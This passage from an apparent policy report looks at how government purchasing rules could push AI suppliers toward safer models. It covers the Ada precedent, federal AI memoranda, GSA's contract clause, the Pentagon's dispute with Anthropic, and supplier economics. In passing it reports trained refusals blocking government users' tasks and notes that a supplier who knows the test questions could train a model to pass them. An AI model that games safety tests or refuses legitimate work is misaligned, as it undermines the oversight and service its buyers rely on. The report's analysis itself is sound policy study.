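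The act works only if the government enforces its own requirement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement must be material, meaning important enough to affect payment. If officials keep paying a supplier they know is breaking a rule, the supplier can use this as strong evidence that the rule was not material. A defense office that had openly accepted C code under the Ada requirement would have had a weak case against the contractor.

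CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced break-ins. It may also do little for contractors' other customers, because it covers contractors' own systems and not the products they sell. A company can keep its defense work on a separate part of its network, secure that part and leave the rest unchanged.

### How the cases compare with Ada

The entries on market share in this table are rough judgements, because no source measures all the markets in the same way.

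| Requirement | Cost to the supplier | Ease of checking | Penalty | Government share of the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | High at first | Language easy to check, quality hard | Almost none | Large in weapons, small in software overall | Much used in weapons, often evaded, rare elsewhere |
| C2 by '92 | Moderate for features, high for evaluation | Hard and slow | Lost sales, in theory | Small | Basic features became standard; stronger ones did not |
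| Common Criteria | Moderate to high | Hard; laboratories test the supplier's claims | Lost national security sales | Small | Many evaluated products; benefit never measured |
| GOSIP | High | Products easy to test; use unchecked | Lost sales, in theory | Small | Products built, but many administrators kept TCP/IP; dropped in 1995 |
| Energy Star | Low until 1997 | Easy | Lost sales, often not enforced | Largest single buyer, but a minority of sales | The whole market followed |
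| Attestations | Low to sign, sometimes high to comply | Hard; few checks | Prosecution for false statements | Small for most software | Optional since January 2026; effect unknown |
| CMMC | High for small firms | Moderate, with outside assessors | Lost contracts and triple damages | Large for defense specialists | Too early to judge |

The cases suggest that compliance depended heavily on how expensive a requirement was and how much performance buyers had to give up. The best evidence comes from changes within a single case, where the buyer and the rules stayed much the same. Suppliers adopted C2 features but not the more expensive mandatory controls, and agencies bought Energy Star computers until the limit ruled out the fastest machines. These comparisons are still imperfect, because users disliked mandatory controls for reasons other than price, and the Pentium II was attractive enough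 to tempt buyers to ignore almost any rule.

The effect of penalties is harder to judge. The strongest penalties apply to CMMC, which doesn't require a supplier to change its product. None of these cases combined an expensive change to a commercial product with reliable checks and a severe penalty, so they can't show whether that combination would work.

Seven requirements from one country are too few to support a general conclusion, especially since they are well-known cases and not a random sample. Requirements that worked without trouble may have left few records, because auditors have little reason to examine them. The seven also had different aims, and several depended on wider changes, such as the growth of the Internet, that would have happened anyway. These cases are more useful for identifying how a purchasing requirement can fail than for estimating how often one succeeds.

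## 2020 to 2026: what US agencies ask of AI suppliers

Since December 2020, presidents and the White House budget office, OMB, have issued five sets of rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Most of the duties fall on the agencies. Suppliers have mainly had to protect government data, provide documents about their models and, since 2025, avoid political bias. None of the rules sets a safety level that a model must reach before an agency can buy it. In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power against a supplier that refused to lift limits on military use of its model.

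### Orders and memoranda from the White House

President Trump's order of December 2020 gave civilian agencies nine principles for their own use of AI, including accuracy, safety and regular monitoring. It also required them to list the AI systems they used. It put no duties on suppliers and exempted AI built into common commercial products such as word processors.

President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, rather than purchasing, to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. This applied whether or not they sold anything to the government. The order left the rules for agencies to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

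OMB issued two memoranda in 2024. The first, in March, covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the risks of each system, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it. If they could not do this by December, they had to stop using the system unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum also encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require adequate testing and safeguards, and to request the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It came closer than the other White House documents to having agencies ask suppliers for a safer product, but each agency could decide whether to do so.

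The second memorandum, issued that autumn, dealt with purchasing. It required contracts for systems that affected rights or safety to make suppliers disclose serious failures, normally within 72 hours. These terms applied to contracts that agencies advertised from 23 March 2025, but the new Trump administration replaced both memoranda on 3 April, less than two weeks later.

The replacements still required agencies to do much of the same testing and monitoring themselves, now for "high-impact" AI, and still allowed waivers. The new purchasing memorandum focused on data ownership, avoiding dependence on one supplier, and favoring American products. Suppliers could not train their models on non-public government data without consent. The suggestion that agencies demand red-teaming results seems to have disappeared.

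In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the order was meant to stop agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB followed in December with guidance on what suppliers had to document and disclose. These requirements addressed how a model behaves, which earlier rules had mostly avoided, but they covered its viewpoint and accuracy, not dangerous failures.

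| Rules | Duties on the agency | Supplier's duties on data, disclosure or viewpoint | Supplier's duties on safer design or safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of December 2020 | Follow nine principles and list AI in use | None | None |
| Order of October 2023 | Follow rules that OMB would write | Report safety tests of the largest models, regardless of sales | None through purchasing |
| Memoranda of 2024 | Assess, test and monitor AI that affects rights or safety | Protect data and disclose serious failures | Testing and safeguards for generative AI, if the agency chose to ask |
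| Memoranda of April 2025 | Assess, test and monitor high-impact AI | Do not train on non-public data without consent | Support the agency's own testing and monitoring |
| Order of July 2025 and memorandum of December | Put the new principles into contracts | Truthfulness, political neutrality and documents about the model | None |

An agency that must test a system before using it has a reason to prefer suppliers who can show good test results, so requirements on agencies may have some indirect effect on suppliers. But the officials who can waive the tests work for the agency that wants the system. The Defense Department's 1987 Ada directives had a similar weakness, because they let each service grant its own waivers.

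### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic's terms forbade using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the dispute over these terms began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude for an internal platform called GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

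In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the later court opinion. President Trump also told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

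Amodei said publicly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Their dispute was therefore mostly about who should set the limits.

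The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off.

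The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, defended the government's position on grounds of democratic accountability. It argued that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's managers. The argument supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but gives less support to the supply chain designation's ban on other defense contractors using Claude in their work for the department.

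### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government from enforcing a ban on Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that these rulings shut Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts but left it free to work with other agencies.

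On 27 August Lin set aside the designation before her, calling the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless". By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It argued instead that it had lost trust in the company, partly because Anthropic had criticized it in the press.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas held for the majority that this definition covers a supplier who builds in refusals, however good its motives. He thought the lack of a back door did not rule out the risk, because Anthropic reshapes Claude's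 behaviour in each new version and the Pentagon would need the updates. He also accepted that examining each contractor's use of Claude separately would have been slow and expensive.

In her dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show it was aimed at deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

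The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The law limits the Pentagon's discretion by requiring the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted his judgement on both points here, so a supplier could not count on these limits to protect it.

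The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its public advocacy on AI safety, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems remains in force for now.

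The Pentagon almost never punished anyone for breaking the Ada requirement, but it penalized Anthropic within a week of its refusal. A large buyer can therefore use its purchasing power against safeguards as well as for them, and AI companies have now seen that resisting such a buyer can bring penalties. The case is weaker evidence about whether a buyer could obtain a safer design, because the dispute was mainly about which uses the contract allowed. A military buyer that wants fewer restrictions on use may still want a model that makes fewer mistakes.

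### GSA's first draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. Its best-known contracts are those of the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products and services. On 6 March 2026, the day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, GSA published a draft clause for AI purchases. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new Schedule contracts in the next update.

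GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained a term much like the one Hegseth had demanded. Suppliers would have to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds.

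As Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) pointed out, the draft term would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is answering. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) therefore went slightly too far in saying that the draft prohibited suppliers from maintaining safety restrictions. A company would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked questions about explosives, for example, but could have kept a model that had learned in training to decline them. The draft contained no explanation of how such a model could also comply with the ban on refusals.

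Much of the rest of the draft concerned data. Suppliers could not train models on government data, had to keep it separate from other customers' data, and had to delete it when the contract ended. Their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary. The draft also banned all foreign AI components.

Several terms had some bearing on safety:

- The system had to summarize the steps between a request and its answer, so that officials could follow and correct it.
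- The supplier had to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours and give daily updates until it had resolved them.
- It had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened the model's safety guardrails or made its answers more biased or less truthful.
- The government could run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, and did not have to reveal them.

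The draft's incident reporting rule used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which mainly covers threats to data and computer systems. If a model gave dangerously wrong medical advice without a security breach, that might not have counted as an incident. The draft also set no minimum score for the government's tests of models.

The draft's only special financial penalty was for political bias. If an agency ended a contract because the supplier had broken the "unbiased AI principles", the supplier had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. Those principles required truthful answers and political neutrality, and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The draft had no similar charge for suppliers whose models turned out to be unsafe.

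### The June draft and its critics

GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the spring update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). On 17 June it published a second draft of the clause in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Another Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), noted that this draft dropped the ban on refusals. The draft also limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and replaced the ban on foreign models with a preference for American ones.

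The June draft applied only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processed government data. It exempted models built into common commercial products and those incidental to the purchase. But it required every company that developed, ran, adapted or supplied the model to attest that it had implemented the clause.

GSA received more than 75 comments. K. Sophie Will of the trade site FedScoop described the main objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were worried about models that one company publishes and another installs for the government. Under the draft, the duties could fall on a publisher that had no government contract and never saw the government's data, or on an installer that had no control over how the model was built.

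Nvidia argued that publishers of open models could not meet the terms, so the clause would exclude their models from government work. It cited a letter in which more than 230 companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and warned that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Palantir, which builds systems around other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the company responsible for everything those models did. It wanted GSA to withdraw the clause and disputed the agency's authority to issue it.

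The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, added that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, asked for the rules to be phased in and for lighter duties for developers of open-weight models.

These companies had a financial interest in lighter terms, but their point about control is sound. A contractor that installs someone else's model can test it, add filters or choose a different one, but cannot change how the developer trained it. A purchasing requirement for safer training would have to apply to the developer, which may prefer to give up government sales than comply.

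### The clause that took effect in October

GSA added the final clause to its purchasing rules at the end of September 2026. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which lets it take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule.

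The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and similar products if the model is a material feature and handles government data. Unlike the June draft, it expressly includes document and office tools with AI features. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that contractors must pass the terms on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run a model that processes government data.

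| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exemptions for common products and incidental use | Language model products that handle government data, including office tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned | American models preferred | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
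| Viewpoint | "Unbiased AI principles" | The same principles, without the reference to diversity | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

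The makers of open models got only part of what they wanted. Contractors need not pass on the foreign-control terms for a model whose developer has published its design, weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models with only their weights published, which include most of the best-known open models.

Much of the evidence of compliance is the contractor's own paperwork. The contractor must show that it passed on the terms, collected attestations from subcontractors and checked them with "best efforts". It must report a material violation within 72 hours. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

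A supplier that breaks the clause can lose the contract. If the government ends a $4 million order for cause, it can also charge the supplier up to $1 million for removing the system. A knowingly false statement of compliance might cost more, because the False Claims Act allows triple damages.

The final clause kept the seven-day notice for changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails. This helps an agency that has already tested a model decide when to test it again. But a supplier that gives notice may still make the change, and a supplier whose guardrails were weak from the start has nothing to report. Agencies' right to test for safety could matter more in the long run, if they have the skill to design good tests and decide in advance which results would make them stop using a model.

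The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, although suppliers must still provide related documents on request. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She thought the principles were unworkable both technically and as contract terms. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected that nobody knew what "ideological content" meant. An official could use the vague term to act against a model because the administration disliked its answers. The power to suspend a model at any time adds to that risk, though it would also let an agency act quickly if a model became dangerous.

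GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts on 6 November. In October it had not yet set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

### Proposals and laws that go further

Congress has considered stronger contract terms. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have required agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it and to include incident reporting in their contracts. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it never became law. In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys and add them to its contracts. These standards are meant to protect models from theft and tampering, so they may do little about a model that behaves badly without outside interference.

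In October 2026, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* reported calls for the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules to address AI. The immediate concern was agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids, which no federal purchasing rule covers. In August, White House officials had said that the government would review closed models for security risks but not open ones, at least for now.

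The stricter safety duties come from laws that apply to AI developers regardless of who their customers are. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to Crowell & Moring. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

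These laws still leave developers many of the decisions about how safe a model should be. A company can avoid the GSA clause by giving up government contracts, but to avoid these laws it would have to stop serving customers in California, New York or Europe, which would cost most AI companies far more than losing a federal order.

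## When would an AI supplier build a safer but costlier system for the government?

A company can avoid a purchasing requirement by giving up the government's business. Its decision depends on how much that business is worth, how much the safer design costs and how its other customers react. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine to affect the decision, and company filings from 2026 show how realistic the numbers are.

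### An illustration of the supplier's choice

Suppose a company sells the same AI model to the government and private customers, and the government decides to buy only a safer design. All amounts are in millions of dollars over the life of the model.

- G is the profit from government sales.
- P is the profit from all other customers.
- F is the one-time cost of developing the safer design.
- d is the share of P that the supplier loses if every customer gets the safer design, for example because it is slower or refuses more requests.
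- M is the extra cost of building and running a separate version for the government.

The table compares the supplier's options with selling only the ordinary model to private customers, for G = 3, P = 100, F = 1 and M = 1.

| Choice | Gain | If d is 5 percent | If d is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every customer the safer design | G − F − dP | 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 | 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Build a separate government version | G − F − M | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
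| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A separate version for the government costs the supplier the equivalent of 1 percent of its private profits. If using the safer design in private sales would cost more than that, say 5 percent, the supplier builds a separate version and private customers see no change. If it would cost less, say 0.5 percent, the supplier earns more by changing the product for everyone.

A cheap separate version therefore helps the government get a safer product but makes other customers less likely to get one. Suppose M is 5 instead of 1, so the supplier would lose 3 million by building a separate version. If d is 1.5 percent, the supplier gives everyone the safer design and gains half a million. If d is 5 percent, it would lose money either way, so it gives up the government's business.

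A larger private market makes the supplier less likely to change its ordinary product. If P grows to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the supplier will make the change only if it costs less than 0.1 percent of private profits.

### Premiums, subsidies and enforcement

The government can make compliance more attractive by paying a higher price or covering part of the development cost. Suppose the safer design costs 4 million to develop instead of 1 million, and d is 0.5 percent. The supplier would lose 1.5 million by changing the product for everyone and 2 million by building a separate version, so it refuses. If the government adds 2 million to the price or pays 2 million towards development, the supplier gains half a million by changing the product for everyone, so it agrees.

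A higher price and a subsidy have the same effect on this supplier, but a subsidy can also help other suppliers. Only the companies that win contracts receive the higher price, whereas the government can publish a safety method it has paid for and so reduce F for every supplier. The National Research Council's proposal to spend $15 million a year on Ada, mostly on tools, relied on similar reasoning.

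Neither payment gives the supplier a reason to provide the safer design to private customers instead of building a separate version, because each adds the same amount to both options. With the original numbers and d at 5 percent, the supplier earns 4 million more by building the separate version. The government would have to pay more than 4 million, on condition that every customer got the safer design, to make up the difference. That is more than the supplier's entire profit from government sales.

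The model also assumes that a supplier who refuses will lose those sales, but under the Ada requirement suppliers who refused often kept them. If officials enforce a rule only one time in three, a supplier who ignores it keeps 2 million on average, more than it would gain by complying in either column of the table. Complying is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the sales is above one-half when d is 0.5 percent, and above two-thirds when d is 5 percent.

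Compliance is also less attractive if the supplier might lose the contract anyway. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the government will exclude it for some unrelated reason after it has paid for the safer design. The expected value of G then falls to 1.5, and a separate version would lose half a million. The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 decision upholding Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems gives AI companies some reason to worry about this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

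### How much AI companies earn from government

The example uses an invented government profit equal to 3 percent of private profit, which makes the government a more important customer than it is for Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). If government and private sales are equally profitable, Anthropic would lose money by giving every customer a safer design that cut its private profits by more than about 1 percent, even if the design cost nothing to develop.

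Figures from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government fit this share. In March 2026 the company's head of public sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that he had expected more than half a billion dollars in yearly recurring revenue from public customers in 2026 (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Anthropic's total revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Quarterly revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Half a billion dollars is about 0.7 percent of the revenue from four such quarters.

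The share may understate how much the government matters to Anthropic as a customer, because the president had told agencies in February to stop using its models, and because contractors who use Claude in government work may count as private customers. But the private business has grown so fast that government sales would be a small part of the total even if they increased greatly. Ramasamy had expected public sector business to reach several billion dollars over the next five years, an amount Anthropic already earns from all its customers in a few weeks.

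Some private buyers matter much more to Anthropic. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of 5 percent each. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies could impose their own safety conditions, as Boeing did with Ada. But they also invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and sell competing models, so their interests are mixed.

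SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026, depends far more on the government. The US government provided 25.2 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 20.9 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion. Much of this money presumably paid for rockets and satellites, since SpaceX is the government's main launch provider. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the division containing xAI and the social network X took in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX's company-wide figure for government revenue does not show how much of the division's revenue came from agencies.

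The government might still have more influence over xAI than its AI purchases alone would give it, because SpaceX would not want a dispute about a chatbot to endanger its launch contracts. SpaceX told investors that worse relations with federal agencies could seriously harm its business.

Contract values also suggest that government revenue is small for the leading developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. They presumably accepted so little because they hoped for larger contracts later or valued the government's endorsement, so a supplier that refused a requirement could lose more than its current government revenue.

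### When refusing costs more than the contract

In the model, a supplier who refuses ends up with zero, but Anthropic's executives said their company could lose much more than its government sales. Ramasamy expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in yearly revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He thought Anthropic could lose at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and others who depend on the department.

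Some private customers hesitated too. According to the same court filings, the dispute disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial companies and led one financial technology firm to halve a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

Executives gave these figures to show a court how much harm the government was doing, so they are probably high. A judge blocked the government-wide ban in March, which limited the damage. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent between the second and third quarters. The filings are better evidence that an official blacklist can frighten private buyers than that it can stop a fast-growing company.

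Such a penalty could push a supplier towards safety or away from it. Suppose refusing a safety requirement would cost the supplier 4 million in other business, and a separate version is technically impossible. At d = 5 percent, the supplier would change the product for everyone and accept a loss of 3 million. But a buyer can use this power for any purpose. The Pentagon used it to demand fewer restrictions, and Anthropic has argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing such demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

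### What safer AI costs

Nobody publishes a figure for d, and it would differ from one safety measure to another. One of the best clues comes from Anthropic's prospectus, where the company said that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Fried reported that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers.

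If Anthropic checked its customers more strictly and cut off everyone who broke the rules, it might lose several times as much revenue as it earns from government agencies. On these figures, government sales alone would not justify accepting a requirement to do this for all customers. The loss would probably be smaller than 5 to 7 percent, because some customers would change their behaviour and stay. Anthropic might also benefit in the long run from stopping distillation, because distillation helps competitors. This estimate covers only restricting who may use the model, and a safer design could cost more or less.

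In 2025 Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers, which check a model's requests and answers for dangerous material such as instructions for chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that the filters raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. Few customers would leave over so few extra refusals, but the added computing cost is large for a company that spends heavily on computers. A supplier can switch on a filter for only some customers, so a separate government version would be fairly cheap.

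Delay could be more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month. If postponing a new model by a month cut that month's revenue by 5 percent, the company would lose $280 million, roughly half of what it had expected to earn from the public sector that whole year. This is only an illustration, because customers would keep using older models and some of the lost sales might come later. Still, many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage without a multiyear commitment, so they could quickly move to a competitor with a better model.

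Government action can interrupt an AI supplier's sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order.

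Linthicum saw this as a drawback of erratic regulation. It could also encourage developers to test a model more thoroughly before release, if they believed better tests would prevent an order. They have less reason to do more testing if they cannot predict what officials will object to.

Companies do not always choose the most profitable option, and Anthropic's legal structure allows it to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, at some cost, which suggests that this duty or the founders' beliefs have some effect on its decisions.

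Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the same prospectus. In his reading, the company will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will develop more powerful models more slowly only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its competitors unless its AI can help build better AI. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may understate what the founders would do in an emergency. Even so, these statements are a reason to doubt that a leading developer would accept a long delay in exchange for less than 1 percent of its revenue.

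### Where the comparison with Ada holds

Ada and AI safety differ in ways that affect almost every term in the model.

| | Ada in weapon software | Safer design in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| When the supplier builds the product | After winning the contract, largely at the government's expense | Usually before the contract, with private customers in mind |
| Private sales at risk | Almost none | Most of the supplier's revenue |
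| Checking compliance | Read the source code | Test the model, which can miss rare failures |
| Pressure on officials | Deliver on time and within budget | Get the most capable model with the fewest limits |
| Number of suppliers | Many contractors and subcontractors | A few leading developers |
| Spread to private customers | Other companies had to adopt the language themselves | Immediate, if the supplier keeps a single model |
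| Other government powers | Few over programming languages | Export controls and access to secret networks and information |

The most important difference is that AI suppliers sell the government the same product they sell everyone else. A contractor who wrote missile software in Ada had no other customers for that software to annoy, so d in the model was close to zero. The contractor could also pass many of its other costs on to the department. An AI developer risks a private business that may be more than a hundred times as large as its government sales. The Ada requirement met a lot of resistance even though hardly any private sales were at stake, so a costly change to a commercial AI model should meet more.

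Agencies can also acquire AI without anyone reviewing a contract. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness measures in AI that public bodies buy from outside companies, notes that agencies get it through small purchases, subscriptions and donations, or as a new feature in software they already own. The makers may claim that their training data and methods are trade secrets, and the study adds that buyers often lack the skills to evaluate the system or bargain with a large technology company.

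Safety is harder to check than a programming language. An inspector can see at a glance whether a file contains Ada or C. No similar inspection shows whether a language model is safe, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and on what users ask. Testers can measure how often the model gives dangerous answers to a set of questions, but a supplier who knows the questions can train it to pass. A buyer therefore needs to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, which takes money and expertise.

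Many public buyers rely on suppliers' own descriptions of their AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, wrote a standard form with 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers. But *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the form, noted that little was known about how agencies used it or what kind of information it produced. Buyers may be able to use the form to identify a supplier with no safety process, but they can't tell from the form alone whether a supplier's answers are true.

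Officials' preferences are another obstacle. Program managers subject to the Ada requirement put their deadlines first. AI buyers want a model that does the job, and a cautious model may refuse. When the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the majority repeated the Defense Secretary's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An unexpected refusal is a safety problem for a soldier who relies on the model. A purchasing requirement would have to distinguish harmful refusals from protective ones, and officials and developers may disagree about which are which.

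With Ada, the Defense Department had to change the habits of many companies and their programmers. A government that wants safer advanced AI has an easier task in one respect, because it needs to influence only a few developers. It can talk to all of them, learn what a requirement would cost and adjust it. But having so few developers also gives each one bargaining power, because an agency that excludes one loses much of its choice.

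An improvement to a single AI model can also reach millions of users at once. Buying Ada software could not improve a bank's programs in the same way. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to build safety into one model and sell it to everybody. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Such training normally reaches all customers.

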